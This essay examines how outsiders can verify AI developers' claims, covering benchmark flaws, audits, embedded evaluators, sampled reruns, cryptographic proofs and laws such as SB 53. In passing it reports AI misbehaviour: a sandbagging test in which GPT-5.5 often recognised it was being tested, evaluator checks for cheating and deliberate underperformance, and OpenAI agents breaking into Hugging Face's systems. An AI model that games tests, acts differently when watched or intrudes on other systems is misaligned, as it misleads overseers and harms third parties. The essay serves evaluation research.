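In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and refers to work under human supervision. The post acknowledges that Anthropic defined the categories, supplied the records and used its own models to do the rating.

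Claude was in effect rating its own work, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss the figure. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, general leniency cannot explain most of the rise, because the model credited Claude with less than 1 percent of February's work. The model could still have rated August's records wrongly. If Claude wrote more of the notes and summaries by then, they might have made its part look larger. Outsiders can't test this without the records. Anthropic could make the index much more convincing by having people rate a random sample from each month, without knowing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

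METR's November assessment partly checked a related claim about how much progress in Anthropic's models had sped up. It used Anthropic's index, which combines benchmark scores, and estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in a system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of unreleased models. METR did its own analysis, but Anthropic supplied the scores, so the two figures together are much weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

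In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also had reason for caution from its 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

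Critics of benchmarks also rely on companies' figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models do much worse on real research than METR's time horizons suggest. He mostly leaves out Anthropic because it has not released equally detailed data. His comparison may well be right, but it depends on how the companies chose and described their tasks.

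### A repeatable score that misleads

SWE-bench Verified seemed to avoid most of these difficulties. Its problems are public, each has automated tests that check the solution, and anyone with access to a model can test it on them. Human reviewers had also screened the problems for unfair tests, and OpenAI praised the benchmark for this in its GPT-5 system card.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. The audit found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required the program to be written in a particular way that the instructions had not mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The 59.4 percent rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because problems that models fail are more likely to be faulty. But the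 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16 percent of the full set is faulty.

Repeating the benchmark would not have exposed its faulty tests, because they would have rejected the same good solutions again. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and could recite details of the original fixes. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects every other solution, so the benchmark may have rewarded memory most on the problems with the worst tests. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

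Sound tests can still measure the wrong thing. METR once ran an AI agent on a few real programming tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed review by a person. This gap is one reason for the harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve quickly on tasks a program can mark, but were weaker where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

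A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But OpenAI's playbook reports that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising the test in 52 percent of samples, compared with none in a control condition. Other testers could repeat this result without learning how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

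### When a model is withdrawn

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun its tests to find mistakes in the reported scores. The withdrawal doesn't make those scores any less likely to be true. Losing the chance to check them matters mainly for results that had not yet received much scrutiny.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early programming model unrelated to the later harness of that name. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, estimated that about a hundred papers had used it. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers who applied, but they now needed the company's permission to repeat the work.

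Old scores also become harder to compare with new ones. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it reran some earlier models, and some estimates changed. An evaluator can rerun only the models it can still access. On LMArena, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in enough comparisons, so their ratings were based on earlier visitors' comparisons with earlier models.

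After a model is withdrawn, people can still check some of its results from saved transcripts. Someone who distrusts how METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation treated cheating could re-score the recorded attempts without running the model. Testing how it would have done with a larger budget or a better harness requires running it again, so somebody has to keep the weights. Anyone can store an openly released model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. If it does, those models could be rerun later, but only by Anthropic or with its permission.

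### Proposed standards for reporting tests

In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests in system cards. Under this standard, developers would explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results led to their conclusion. Readers who are given only a score usually have to guess all of this.

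OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, covers outside evaluations more generally. It recommends that a report state:

- whether it is comparing models, estimating the most a model can do, or testing safeguards;
- what the tasks involve;
- which model, settings, tools, harness and safeguards the evaluator used;
- the budget, including the number of attempts, the time and the cost;
- how the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance;
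- how the evaluator looked for cheating, leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

A report that followed this advice would have prevented most confusion over Astra's two scores, since comparing companies requires a shared harness, while estimating the most a model can do requires the best one available. However, the list does not include disclosing tests that the evaluator ran but left out, so a report on only the best of 27 private versions could satisfy every item. It also allows omissions for security or confidentiality, which are the source of the disputes between companies and evaluators. In October, according to CNA, METR proposed that developers also permit private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access.

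Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. If she is right, an evaluator's approval is largely a judgement, and other researchers can't improve the methods behind it unless they see the evidence. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a serious reason to withhold some of that evidence, but not to hide how much a conclusion depends on it. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

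## Ways to support a report when a full rerun is impossible

Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic could not see most of the evidence behind it or repeat the work. The assessment was still worth more to them than Anthropic's word, because people outside Anthropic had looked at the evidence. Robert Boyle relied on witnesses for much the same reason when hardly anyone could build an air pump. Other ways to support an AI developer's report are to let someone rerun a small random part of the work, use cryptography to show what a computer did, or impose legal penalties for misreporting.

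### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea.

| Level | What auditors get | What they must assume | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
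| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing several versions of a model, plus written statements from the company | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
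| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks down to the chips, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

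An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which combined three weeks of testing with OpenAI's answers to a checklist, was roughly at this level. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its release records with its stated policy. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results this way, but would probably miss a secret training run. Only the two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet. For now, an audit is therefore useful mainly to readers who worry that a company has been careless, and offers little help to those who suspect an elaborate fraud.

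Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In setting dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, they assume that significant investment begins soon, so the dates are closer to targets than forecasts.

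An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on and to downgrade it when those conditions change. A reader should check that the audited version is the one in use.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same at his company and give the evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

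The negotiations that followed were harder. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

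Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better in this respect because METR takes no payment.

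OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts | That run only; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
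| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This provision is useful, although OpenAI might decline only to protect a trade secret.

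Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation, that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the work but objected that none of the assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

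Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, spent six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

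If Apollo finds no sign that training rewarded models for working against their developers, readers will have much better reason to believe that it didn't than if they had only OpenAI's statement. But the four assessments cover only a few questions, so readers still won't have grounds for thinking that OpenAI is safe in general.

### Whether an audit only moves the trust

A sceptic could say that audits solve nothing, because the reader can't rerun the audit either and must trust the auditor instead of the developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that AI audits have rarely held organisations accountable for their systems.

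But even an imperfect auditor can make a report stronger evidence. Suppose the crystal laboratory would report success 90 percent of the time if its recipe works and 10 percent of the time if it does not. An auditor then approves 95 percent of the true reports and 30 percent of the false ones. The chance of an approved report is 85.5 percent if the recipe works and 3 percent if it does not, so the likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 28.5. A chemist who initially gave the recipe a 20 percent chance of working should be about 88 percent confident after an approved report, compared with about 69 percent without the audit. If the auditor approves every report, the ratio stays at 9.

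The sceptic's point is therefore strongest when an auditor would approve a report whatever the audit found. This is a danger when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes them more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted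 less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. No audit firm would depend heavily on one client, and payment would not depend on the findings. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. They also propose standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Without them, a company could approach five auditors and hire the most lenient, which would weaken the evidence much as publishing only the best of five experiments would.

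An auditor's track record also helps, and so does METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report. But AI auditors have short track records, and outsiders can rarely find out whether an audit missed something. Frontier AI companies also still choose their evaluators, so the sceptic is partly right about current audits but wrong to think better audits are impossible.

### Rerunning a random part of the work

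A checker can learn a surprising amount from a small sample. Suppose a developer divides the log of a training run into 1,000 segments and has falsified 50 of them, or 5 percent. A checker picks 60 segments at random and reruns each one. The chance that all 60 are genuine is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 0.04

so the checker has a better than 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment. This figure hardly depends on the length of the log. With 100,000 segments, of which 5 percent were false, 60 checks would still give a chance of about 95 percent.

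The same sample is much less likely to include a false segment when few are false. If 10 of the 1,000 segments are false, the checker has a 46 percent chance of picking at least one, and if only one is false, the chance is 6 percent. Sixty clean checks are therefore good evidence that the log is mostly genuine, but not that all of it is. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every false segment. If half of them look genuine when rerun, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 falls to about 78 percent.

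The developer must hand over the whole log before learning which segments the checker will pick. Otherwise it could falsify the segments that won't be checked, much as an author could choose convenient bases for a primality test. Readers also have to trust that the checker chose the segments at random and that the log is complete, because a rerun cannot reveal a training run that the developer never logged.

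A rerun segment of training rarely matches the original exactly, because chips may add and round numbers in a different order. The checker needs a tolerance, meaning the largest difference that still counts as a match. The checker can set it by rerunning the same segment several times on the same kind of chip and measuring how much the results vary. If the tolerance is so tight that 2 percent of genuine segments fail, an honest developer has a 70 percent chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. If it is too loose, a segment trained on slightly different data might pass. A sensible checker would rerun any failed segment before accusing anyone. Exact arithmetic removes the problem, but the developer has to plan for it before training.

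Testers can already spot-check test results, because they can repeat 60 tests without training a model, but spot checks of frontier training are still mostly a proposal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that researchers still need better ways to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun. They also suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate a data centre's total computation. If the work declared in the log accounted for only half of that total, inspectors would know that the log was incomplete.

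### Hashes, trusted chips and cryptographic proofs

Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, lets a developer show later that it has not changed the file. Before a test, an evaluator could write down the questions, the scoring rule and the number of planned attempts, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish the file's hash. After the test, the evaluator releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This takes very little effort for a file of any size, including a model's weights.

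A matching hash is evidence that the file existed when somebody published the hash and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the evaluator followed the plan. It is most useful against selective reporting, provided the evaluator commits to every planned test. Since 2005, leading medical journals have used a similar safeguard by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

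Attestation uses a chip to provide evidence about a computation. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip.
2. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash with its key.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

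If the program also hashes the model's weights, the signed record can support the claim that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. For this claim, the reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program instead of the developer. Nvidia's H100 chips already have the necessary features. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion parameters in the H100's protected mode and found that it usually slowed them by less than 7 percent. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations that let the developer keep its model secret and the evaluator keep its questions secret, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small systems that were not in production.

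A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model, and produces a file showing that the model with that hash gave a stated output for a stated input. Anyone can check the file quickly without seeing the weights. Such proofs usually rely on random challenges, like the bases in the Miller-Rabin test, but the challenges are derived from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't simply choose easy ones. The proof is close to a transferable argument, since a reader can check it without trusting the developer. The reader still depends on the checking software and some well-studied mathematical assumptions. A separate check has to show that the developer's customers get the same model.

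The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported taking almost 15 minutes to produce a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. The same chip could run that pass without a proof in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems are probably faster, but an agent working for hours makes a vast number of such passes.

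Proofs of training are meant to show that a stated procedure produced a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed spot-checking the segments between saved checkpoints. Proving each training step cryptographically takes more computation. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this in 2024 for an image model with 10 million parameters, and each step, which used 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove. The larger Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters, so proving a frontier run this way is far from practical for now.

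Researchers have found weaknesses in some trusted hardware and in some proposed proofs of training, so readers should treat both as evidence and not as guarantees.

Baker and colleagues studied how rival governments might combine such methods to enforce a treaty. They proposed six layers of checks, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three based on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They thought governments could probably evade the technical layers until research had advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An honest employee can also reveal things that a hash would not, such as an undeclared training run.

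### What legal penalties add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law requires them to publish their safety standards, sets up a system for reporting safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, as Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* explains. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish, but have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025).

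The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the company must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

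A penalty makes a report stronger evidence only if it makes false reports less likely. Suppose the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of falsely reporting a success, with 4 percentage points due to honest error and 6 to dishonesty. A law that deterred half the dishonesty would cut the total to 7 percent and raise the chemist's confidence after the report from 69 to 76 percent. Deterring all of it would raise her confidence only to 85 percent, because fines don't prevent mistakes that nobody notices. How much a law deters depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, though the publicity might hurt it more.

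Legal duties to publish also make omissions more informative. A company could leave safety results out of a voluntary document for many reasons, but if it leaves out results it must publish, it is either breaking the law or relying on an exception that it should be able to name. But fear of penalties can lead companies to replace exact claims with vague ones that nobody could call false, so readers may get statements that are more reliable but less informative.

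Older laws can apply too. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls its safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make it give up profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports about the attack. Bonta's claims are only allegations, but the case could require OpenAI to produce internal records that voluntary evaluators would never see.

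### Honest numbers from the wrong test

All these methods can show that people did the work they reported, but none can fix a bad test. If OpenAI had produced a perfect cryptographic proof of GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark would still have contained at least 82 problems with faulty tests.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for treaties. Inspectors might establish that a country used fewer operations than an agreed maximum to train a model, or that the model scored below an agreed level on a test of dangerous abilities. Somebody would still have to work out whether staying within those limits made the world safer.

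Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about other settings. A reader who wants to know how a model will behave in a hospital or a bank therefore needs evidence that the test predicts behavior there, such as a comparison of earlier models' scores with their behavior after release.
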